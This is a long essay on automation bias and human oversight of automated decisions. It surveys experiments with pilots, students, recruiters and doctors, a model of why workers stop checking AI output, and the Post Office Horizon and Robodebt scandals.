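Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements of its own, and some of it applies only where time is short. She thought people could solve problems impressively when they weren't rushed, so a manager with a week to read a market analysis is much better placed than a plant operator with ten seconds. Her point about practice applies to both. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. People have since raised the same concern in medicine. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on training, even if a company automated to save on staff.

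### What students and pilots did with an imperfect aid

Bainbridge's argument does not establish how much the machine itself reduces people's attention, since they might have missed the same things without it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. They recruited 80 undergraduates, with no flying experience required, and had each complete eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes.

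The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took the most constant attention. In another, a marker moved across a map, and the student pressed a button whenever it passed a coloured triangle. A third part showed four gauges, and the student had to respond when any of them entered a red zone. For half the students, the fourth part showed messages from an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid might miss events or give faulty advice, but that the map and gauges were always right. The students could catch any mistake by checking the map and gauges.

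The eight flights included 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, gave no advice on six and wrong advice on six. The other half of the students faced the same events without an aid.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 94% correct responses | 82% correct responses |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 41% missed | 3% missed |
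| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | followed the advice 65% of the time | no advice to follow |
| All 100 | 89% correct responses | 84% correct responses |

The aid made the students better overall but far worse at catching the events it failed to announce. Students without an aid almost never missed those events, so the events weren't especially hard to see. The experimenters counted any button press as noticing, even a wrong one, which makes the 3% miss rate look a little too low. The comparison is still fair because they applied the same rule to both groups. Whether the aid was worth having depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Five more correct responses in every hundred are a clear gain if all the events matter equally, but may not be if one of the unannounced events is an engine fire.

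On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Many of them therefore followed its wrong advice even though they believed it missed nearly one event in five. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more mistakes of both kinds. This doesn't prove that the feeling caused the mistakes, but it suggests that students left part of their duty to the aid.

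Skitka offered several explanations in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). People like to save mental effort. They also try less hard when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. For example, people clap less loudly in a group than alone. They may instead defer to the computer as an authority cleverer than they are. The 1999 experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed.

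Professional pilots, though better trained than students in a laboratory, acted on a false warning too. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which Aviation Today also describes, the aircraft's warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They still believed in their standard but had not applied it, and interviews alone would not have revealed this.

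### Second pilots, reminders and accountability

An airline might respond by adding a second person or telling crews to check the aid's advice. Skitka's report describes another experiment that tested these remedies, with 144 students in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. The experimenters told some crews that they could verify the advice and others that they must. They taught a third group about both kinds of mistake and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every piece of advice.

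None of this reduced the number of unannounced events that crews missed. Only the teaching about mistakes significantly reduced how often crews followed wrong advice. The second crew member, the instruction to verify and the on-screen reminder did not. Crews taught about mistakes followed wrong advice on average on 2.6 of the six occasions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. That is a useful improvement, but they still followed wrong advice more than 40% of the time.

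Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told students in advance that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which part they would have to justify. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed less wrong advice. Having to justify their speed or their performance on the joystick task brought no comparable benefit. This is unsurprising, because a person who has to justify being slow has a good reason to accept the computer's advice without checking it. An office that grades clerks on how many cases they close each hour holds them accountable in a way that discourages checking.

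The evidence from pilots is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put experienced pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights and made some of them accountable. This had no significant effect on performance, perhaps because professional pilots already felt about as accountable as an experimenter could make them. But the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same link among students and commercial pilots. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, an airline can't produce the same result by telling its pilots that they are accountable.

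A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an automated aid for telling friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

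Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people who work with automation. In both, the researcher was present as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effect would last. With no authority figure in the room, Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The two groups' scores differed, but he did not consider the results conclusive. This evidence is weak support for laws that require institutions to appoint human overseers, who may have to stay attentive for years without being observed.

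### Recruiters with a better algorithm

All these experiments compare an aid with no aid, or one way of supervising people with another. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested what happens when the aid gets better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 applicants from their CVs. The applicants had taken a standard test, so he could compare each judgement with a real score. He randomly assigned each recruiter an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no algorithm.

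The recruiters with the better algorithm judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and more often just accepted the recommendation. Those with the worse algorithm put in more effort and learned during the task when to depart from the algorithm's recommendations. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

This result is more worrying than Skitka's, because her students did better overall with the aid, but there is less evidence for it. Dell'Acqua registered his plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards, but he released the study as a working paper before any journal had reviewed it. No applicant's job depended on the judgements, and recruiters may read CVs more carefully when they expect to work with the person hired. One experiment can't establish how common the effect is. Nor does the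 study show that worse algorithms are generally better. A company that deliberately bought a worse one would presumably lose more from its mistakes than it gained from alert recruiters, at least in tasks where people check poorly anyway.

His experiment does undermine the assumption that if an algorithm improves when tested alone, decisions made with it will improve too. To find out whether they do, a company has to test the recruiter and the algorithm together.

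### Doctors who receive wrong advice from an LLM

The aids in these experiments produced short messages or ratings. An LLM explains its advice in fluent paragraphs. This could make mistakes easier to catch, because a doctor can examine the reasons, or harder, because the reasons may persuade her.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical sources. One group saw the model's original advice. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

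Doctors who saw the original advice averaged about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, against about 73% for those who saw the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and had other sources to check it against, and their training had covered this problem.

The trial was small and was released as a preprint. It had no group working without an LLM, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have been better off without one. The errors were also far more frequent than most hospitals would tolerate. That could make the result look worse than ordinary practice, because more errors do more damage. But a doctor who sees three bad answers in six is more likely to become suspicious than one who sees one in a hundred, so doctors might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

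Earlier experiments with other kinds of software point the same way. The Decision Lab's *Aligning AI Deployment With Human Accountability* cites one by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students used an electronic prescribing system. When the system's guidance was wrong, errors from following it rose by 56.9% compared with having no guidance. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed written cases with predictions from an AI system. Their accuracy improved with the system's standard predictions but fell by 11.3 percentage points with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing some clinicians images that explained what the model had based its prediction on did not significantly reduce this drop in accuracy. Buchanan had hoped in 1976 that programs would help managers by showing how they reached a solution.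 That may still be possible, but an explanation isn't enough by itself, even for an expert.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of trusting the machine too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual sources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored about 92%. Many of the doctors could evidently have got a better answer from GPT-4 than the one they gave. Some of the gap may come from the researchers having written better prompts than the doctors did, but these doctors don't seem to have trusted the machine too much.

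Bainbridge had collected earlier cases. At one automated plant, operators on the night shift turned the automation off and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there. In one experiment, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Another researcher had observed that people let the computer carry on when they weren't busy and overrode it when they were, which is a bad arrangement if the computer was there to help with heavy workloads.

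Sometimes people reject advice because they don't like it. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports research in which managers ignored an AI system's rating of an employee when they wanted a different one. If a company introduces such a system to make reviews fairer, managers might cite it only when its ratings match their own.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

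The useful measure of oversight is therefore how often people follow a machine's advice when it's right and reject it when it's wrong. An institution can only measure this if it learns the correct answer for at least some cases. A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, because a reviewer who overrides one recommendation in five at random looks independent but makes the results worse.

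### Stopping for good reasons

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that unchecked delegation needn't be the psychological failing most of these researchers consider it. The worker in their model has no bias and knows exactly how reliable the AI system is. She stops checking because the burden outweighs the benefit to her, even though her employer would benefit greatly if she checked.

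In the model, the worker chooses the probability *d* of delegating a task to the AI system, and how much effort *s* to spend on verifying its output. She succeeds at the task by hand with probability *p_w*, and the AI system succeeds with probability *p_a*. The chance that her verification detects an error is φ(*s*), which rises with effort but by less and less. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. The overall probability of success is then:

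*p* = (1 − *d*)·*p_w* + *d*·*p_a* + *d*·(1 − *p_a*)·φ(*s*)·*p_w*

The first term covers tasks she does herself and gets right, and the second covers tasks the AI system gets right. The third covers tasks the system gets wrong, but where she detects the error and then succeeds by hand. She weighs her own gain from success and loss from failure against the effort. The institution has its own, usually larger, gains and losses, and bears only part of the burden of her effort. It sees the outcome but doesn't control how she works.

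A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the interests of the worker and the institution can diverge. Suppose a check takes the worker 5 units of effort and finds 80% of errors. A missed error does 100 units of harm to her and 1,000 to the institution, measured on the same scale as effort. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, a check spares her 0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8 units of harm on average, so it is worth the effort. The institution then buys a better machine, which is wrong 2% of the time. A check now spares her only 0.02 × 0.80 × 100 = 1.6 units, so she stops checking. It would still spare the institution 16 units, more than three times the effort it takes.

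The better machine doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. With the old one, 10 items in every hundred were wrong and she caught 8, so 2 got through. With the new one, 2 are wrong and both get through because she no longer checks. A smaller improvement would have left the institution worse off. Checking is worth her while only if the machine is wrong more than 6.25% of the time, so if the new machine were wrong 6% of the time, she would stop checking and 6 errors would get through, three times as many as before. Dell'Acqua's recruiters behaved much like this, although he did not measure what a mistake or a minute of reading was worth to them.

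Huang and colleagues also show that the same AI system can raise one worker's value to an institution and lower another's. Take the numbers from their own example, in which workers succeed 75% of the time by hand and the AI system succeeds 65% of the time. Consider two workers who are equally efficient by hand, and each worth 6.75 units to the institution before the AI system arrives. (These figures follow from their formulas with an efficiency of 0.5, and with a skill at detecting errors of 0.1 for one worker and 1 for the other.)

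The worker who is bad at detecting errors now delegates everything and verifies nothing. Her success rate falls to 65% and her value to the institution to 4.9, but she is still better off because she saves so much effort. The worker who is good at detecting errors also delegates everything, but she verifies the output and redoes what is wrong. Her success rate rises to about 80% and her value to about 8.5. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their earlier work, when skill at checking an AI system didn't matter.

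A slight improvement in the AI system can move a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. For a given amount of verification, her benefit rises or falls in proportion to how much she delegates, so her best choice is one extreme or the other. A supervisor who expects carelessness to grow gradually might therefore see no warning signs before the worker abandons the old way of working.

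This is a theory about what could happen. Its basic version treats each task separately, so it leaves out the loss of skill through lack of practice that Bainbridge's operators suffered. It also assumes that a worker knows how often the AI system fails, whereas Skitka's students guessed wrong. The main results persist when the model is extended to cover mistaken beliefs and harder or easier tasks.

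The experiments can't easily separate bias from this kind of calculation. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and a rational student might well have decided that missing a few gauges was acceptable if it let them concentrate on the joystick. Holding people accountable made them more accurate, which fits this explanation because it gave them more reason to avoid mistakes. Teaching people about the mistakes also helped, which fits less well because the teaching didn't change anyone's rewards. And the pilots who shut down an engine on one false message seem to have broken a rule that they would have endorsed whatever following it required. Bias and calculation probably both play a part, in proportions that vary with the job.

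The distinction matters to an institution that wants its staff to keep checking. If they stop because of bias, training might help. If they stop because checking isn't worth the effort to them, training in how to check won't change much, and the institution has to make checking easier or give them more reason to do it. In the illustration with the 2% error rate, it could reduce the effort of a check to below 1.6 units, perhaps by putting the evidence next to the machine's answer. It could also raise the worker's loss from a missed error above 312.5, but that would mean punishing her more than three times as hard for a mistake the machine made. Huang and colleagues warn that changing workers' incentives can also make the institution worse off at some levels.

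The institution could also plant known errors in a further 5% of items. If it treated missing one of these like missing a real error, the worker would face errors 7% of the time, and a check would save her 5.6 units, just enough to be worth making. The planted errors would also show how many she catches. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Airports avoid this problem in baggage screening, where software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener straight afterwards that the weapon was a test.

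## The Post Office prosecutions and the trust placed in Horizon

For more than a decade, Britain's Post Office took the branch account figures from its Horizon computer system as correct. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted that person as well. It had no test for the accounts comparable to an airport's test of its baggage screeners, which works because the airport knows which weapons are fictional.

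The figures came from Horizon, accounting software that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office introduced from 1999. Most of the people the Post Office prosecuted were subpostmasters, self-employed contractors who ran branches, usually alongside a shop.

### How a software fault could look like theft

Horizon recorded each sale, withdrawal and cash delivery, and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted the cash and entered the total. If the count was lower than the calculated figure, the branch had a shortfall. The subpostmaster would see the same £1,000 shortfall whether somebody had taken £1,000 from the till or the software had recorded a £1,000 delivery twice, making the calculated figure too high.

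In 2015 a fault of this kind occurred at Dalmellington in Scotland. A subpostmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 to a small outreach branch when the screen failed to clear. She pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the money as arriving four times, which added a nonexistent £24,000 to the accounts.

The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office pursued them for shortfalls of any cause. From 2005 they couldn't set a disputed sum aside in Horizon, and had to pay it or accept it as a debt before the branch could start the next accounting period. Some who had no money recorded cash they didn't have, hoping the error would correct itself. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting, whatever had caused the shortfall.

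The Post Office brought most of the cases itself as private prosecutions, so it was the supposed victim, investigator and prosecutor at once. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people were prosecuted, of whom only 50 to 60 escaped conviction, and about 236 went to prison.

### Seema Misra's conviction

Seema Misra took over the branch at West Byfleet in Surrey in 2005 and had shortfalls from the start. In January 2008 auditors calculated that more than £74,000 was missing. She pleaded guilty to false accounting but denied theft, and at her trial in October 2010 she blamed Horizon.

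Misra's lawyers had asked for more of the system's data and for records of its known faults, and they tried to have the case stopped because they hadn't received enough. The judges let it continue. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence in support of Horizon. In his summing-up the judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money, no sign that she had spent or hoarded it, and nothing incriminating in her home. He asked them whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was "fundamentally robust and reliable". They convicted her, and she was pregnant when he sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

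Days before Misra's trial, the Post Office received a Fujitsu paper about a fault that had produced wrong figures in about 60 branches, but it did not tell the defence. After the verdict, one of its lawyers wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known of faults and failed to tell the courts, in breach of his duty as an expert witness. (Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained that duty to him.) The Post Office did not pass this advice to Misra. The advice emerged during her appeal, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021, more than ten years after she went to prison.

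### The judgement of whom to believe

A criminal court is supposed to convict someone of theft only if the prosecutor proves that money is missing and that the accused dishonestly took it. The Post Office relied mostly on Horizon to show that money was missing, then treated the shortfall as much of the proof that the subpostmaster had dishonestly taken it. It no longer had to judge whether to believe a subpostmaster who denied taking money or the accounts.

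The case of Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, shows how far the standard fell. The Post Office charged her with theft over a shortfall of about £36,000, although its investigator had reported that he found no evidence of theft. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money and not to blame Horizon. The Court of Appeal cleared both women in 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall in an unreliable system as an "incontrovertible loss" and had proceeded as if the accused had to prove that no loss had occurred. Australia's Robodebt scheme later put welfare recipients in a similar position.

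Even a fairly reliable system could not justify this. Suppose that in one year, thieves take a large sum from 20 branches of a hypothetical 10,000-branch network, and the software falsely shows a large shortfall in another 30. The software is right about 99.7% of the branches, and an honest witness might call it robust, yet 30 of the 50 people under suspicion are innocent. A prosecutor needs to know how often a reported shortfall is false, which can't be worked out from the system's overall reliability.

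### The presumption that the computer was working

English law was once stricter about computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer's statement as evidence unless someone showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing it inaccurate because of improper use. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault could not have affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the section.

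In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, advised Parliament to repeal section 69 without replacing it. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was rolling out Horizon. Courts then returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. If a defendant shows that the software may not have been working properly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was.

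Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes this as a low threshold in principle. It was much higher in practice because, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, the defendant needs evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A subpostmaster could say that the figures made no sense, but Fujitsu held the error logs. Defendants could ask a judge to order disclosure, but judges often refuse such orders when computer evidence is in dispute, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London.

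The repeal deserves only some of the blame, because section 69 was not a demanding test. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, although she was not a computer expert. The Post Office could probably have met the test by calling Jenkins, who testified against Misra anyway. The presumption probably did more damage in cases that never reached a jury, where a defendant without an expert or any logs had little with which to challenge the printout and good reason to plead guilty. A rule requiring the Post Office to hand over its list of known faults would have helped these defendants more than the old certificate.

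### What the courts, Parliament and the inquiry found

A civil court was the first to examine Horizon thoroughly. More than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office, which settled for about £58 million. Most of the money went on legal costs. Mr Justice Fraser still gave judgment in December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*. He worked through 29 alleged bugs and found that the original version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was slightly better but still had many faults, and only the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust. He compared the Post Office's defence of the system to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

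That judgment opened the way for criminal appeals. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the defendants could not have had fair trials, and that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure made the prosecutions an affront to the court's conscience. It upheld the other three convictions because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

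Appeals were slow, though, and by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions. Parliament then took the highly unusual step of quashing convictions as a class, without a judge looking at the individual cases. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 covered convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for offences such as theft or false accounting at a branch that used Horizon. Ministers accepted that this would clear some guilty people, and some lawyers objected to politicians overruling courts. The law's default was now to believe the person instead of the computer, which was probably the only practical choice so long after the events. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports 611 convictions quashed under the Act.

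The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, heard from 298 witnesses and examined nearly 2.3 million pages, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm and with compensation. Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry* gives its main findings. Up to 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal, six of them former subpostmasters. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. Thousands suffered serious financial loss. Sir Wyn also found that some employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

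### Compensation, police and law reform in 2026

The Justice Gap, citing a parliamentary committee, reports that the three Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026, but 2,434 people had yet to receive full redress and 1,528 of them had not received an offer. Fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days, against a target of 30. Another 174 people had not answered letters about whether their convictions qualified for quashing, and a lawyer for claimants suggested that many were unable to reply because of fear and mistrust. According to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), in October the government updated its public dashboard, which tracks its progress on the inquiry's recommendations.

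Some prosecutions remain outside this settlement. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported delays in reviewing those cases. Other subpostmasters were convicted on figures from Capture, an earlier accounting program.

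In 2026, the 111 investigators on the police investigation had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. Their commander warned that this could take up to five years longer without nearly twice the staff, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Headlines from 30 November, collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, reported 15 suspects.

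The presumption is still in place despite all of this. The government's call for evidence on it ran from January to April 2025. In March 2026 peers were still asking what had come of that call, and Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after the minister favoured changing court rules instead.

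The *1 May 2026 minutes* of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly. The committee approved a draft aimed at compliance with existing laws on hearsay and machine-produced statements, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not change the hearsay part.

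The committee's concern is reasonable, since text messages, breath tests and phone records appear in a huge number of trials. But under the withdrawn amendment, unchallenged evidence would still have been admitted without proof. In a letter to Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, the minister also listed countries whose courts function under stricter rules, including France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

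The Ministry of Justice has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device merely records, such as a photograph. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in policing and justice, proposes three tiers of scrutiny, with the most for complex probabilistic systems and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This seems better than treating a breathalyser and an AI system alike. The project would also shift the burden of proof to the prosecution. Baroness Kidron raised the problem of AI systems producing plausible but false information, and lawyers have already filed citations that an LLM invented. She asked how anyone accused because of a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system", as Parallel Parliament records. A court rule that doesn't answer her question would leave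 future defendants in the same position as Seema Misra.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that make it hard to hold anyone accountable for harm done with computers. She wrote before Horizon existed, and the Post Office case fits some of these barriers much better than others.

Blame for the Horizon prosecutions is clearly hard to divide because so many people contributed. Engineers at Fujitsu maintained Horizon, Post Office auditors and investigators used its figures, lawyers presented them in court, executives defended them, and ministers oversaw a company the state owned. This helps to explain why police are working through eight million documents, but it explains less about the decision to prosecute. In most criminal cases the victim, the investigator and the prosecutor are separate,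 and each can stop the others' mistakes. The Post Office was all three, so defendants might have been safer if more organisations had been involved.

**Bugs accepted as natural.** If everyone regards bugs as an unavoidable hazard, nobody seems to be at fault for them. Nissenbaum replied that some programmers are more careful than others and can be held responsible for how careful they are. Fujitsu's engineers routinely logged faults in Horizon, but in public the Post Office avoided admitting that bugs could affect branch accounts. In 2013 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked her husband for a less emotive word than "bug", and he suggested "exception" or "anomaly". A jury that assumed every large program has bugs would have been harder to persuade that Misra was a thief.

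**The computer as scapegoat.** Nissenbaum describes a barrier to accountability in which people blame the computer to avoid answering for what they did with it, as when a bank clerk tells a customer that the computer made the mistake. For years the Post Office instead blamed people to protect the computer. Scapegoating the computer became relevant only after 2019, once newspapers had begun to describe the affair as the work of a faulty IT system. Horizon produced the false shortfalls, but people brought the theft charges and withheld documents from a defence lawyer.

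Ownership without liability is the barrier that fits Horizon best. Software companies claim the full rights of owners, while their contracts disclaim responsibility for what the software does. Fujitsu controlled the system and the detailed records, and the subpostmasters, who could inspect neither, paid for the errors. Fujitsu has acknowledged a "moral obligation" to help with the cost of redress, which may reach £2 billion, but it had paid nothing towards it by the time of the committee's report. The Post Office also avoided liability, because its contracts let it choose the software and collect the losses from subpostmasters.

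### Would paper records have made a difference?

One might object that computers had little to do with any of this, because an organisation willing to act as the Post Office did could also have concealed errors in a paper ledger. Lawyers withheld evidence, and executives denied what they had reason to know. The inquiry heard that after the subpostmaster Martin Griffiths took his own life in 2013, the Post Office paid his widow compensation in instalments and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

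Capture gives this objection some support. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that Capture ran from floppy disks, some of them corrupted, and was not networked like Horizon, yet the Post Office prosecuted people over its figures in the 1990s. He accused the Post Office, which was opposing the first Capture appeal, of still arguing that "the computer cannot be wrong". So the Post Office had this attitude before Horizon. But Capture was also software, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened with paper accounts.

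Concealment also explains only part of what went wrong. The inquiry found that a number of employees knew or should have known about the faults, but the magistrates, jurors and defence solicitors were hiding nothing and had no stake in Horizon's reputation. When a computer used in thousands of branches calculated that money was missing, they believed it. Without their honest trust, the concealment would have been much less effective.

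Paper records would also have made it harder to convict subpostmasters wrongly. A subpostmaster with a ledger can go through it line by line with an accountant, and a lawyer can cross-examine the clerk who made the entries. Nobody presumes that the clerk added up correctly. With Horizon, a company held the transaction records and could change them without the subpostmasters knowing. A clerk's error also usually stays in one branch, whereas a software error could affect many branches because they all ran the same software.

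The same managers would therefore probably have wronged some subpostmasters even with paper records, but many fewer. Prosecution rates from before 1999 might help to show how many fewer, although a defence lawyer could attribute a rise after that date to false losses in Horizon, while a Post Office manager could attribute it to Horizon detecting thefts that the ledgers had missed.

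## Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Like the subpostmasters, these people had to disprove a figure that a computer had produced. But while Horizon's false shortfalls were unintended, Robodebt calculated debts by the method its designers had chosen. That method was unlawful, and government lawyers had raised doubts about it before the scheme began.

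### What officers checked by hand

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits through Centrelink, its welfare agency. Recipients declared their earnings each fortnight because Australian law bases benefits on what a person earned in that fortnight. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each recipient, often as a single total for the year. For some years the department had compared the two records to find recipients who might have declared too little.

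A mismatch didn't prove that anyone owed money, so officers treated it as a reason to open the file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was an easy explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay records, and only then might the department raise a debt. This description comes from the overview by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, which the law blog barnoldlaw reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). (A royal commission is a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence.)

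In early 2015 the department proposed to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. The new system would show each person her employer's figure and ask her to explain any discrepancy online. If she didn't reply, or couldn't give details that the department accepted, the system would spread the employer's total evenly over the period and calculate a debt from the result. In most cases no officer would be involved.

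Staff ran a manual version in 2015. The department fully launched the online version in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, the same as the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from the scheme, and they depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to go online.

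### How averaging produced a false debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing and declaring no income. Her employer has reported A$26,000 and her declarations add up to zero, so the comparison shows a large discrepancy even though she has been honest.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system then divided the annual income by the number of fortnights in the year and compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. In this case the average is A$1,000, which the system assigns to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

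The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test, which reduces a benefit once the recipient's earnings pass a certain amount. The real thresholds varied with the benefit and the year, so this example uses simple, invented figures. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 in a fortnight would reduce the benefit by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450.

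| Per fortnight | While she worked | While she was on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the system assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit the system thought she was due | not relevant | A$50 |
| Overpayment the system inferred | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. The department could add a 10% penalty, which makes A$6,435. The correct figure is zero.

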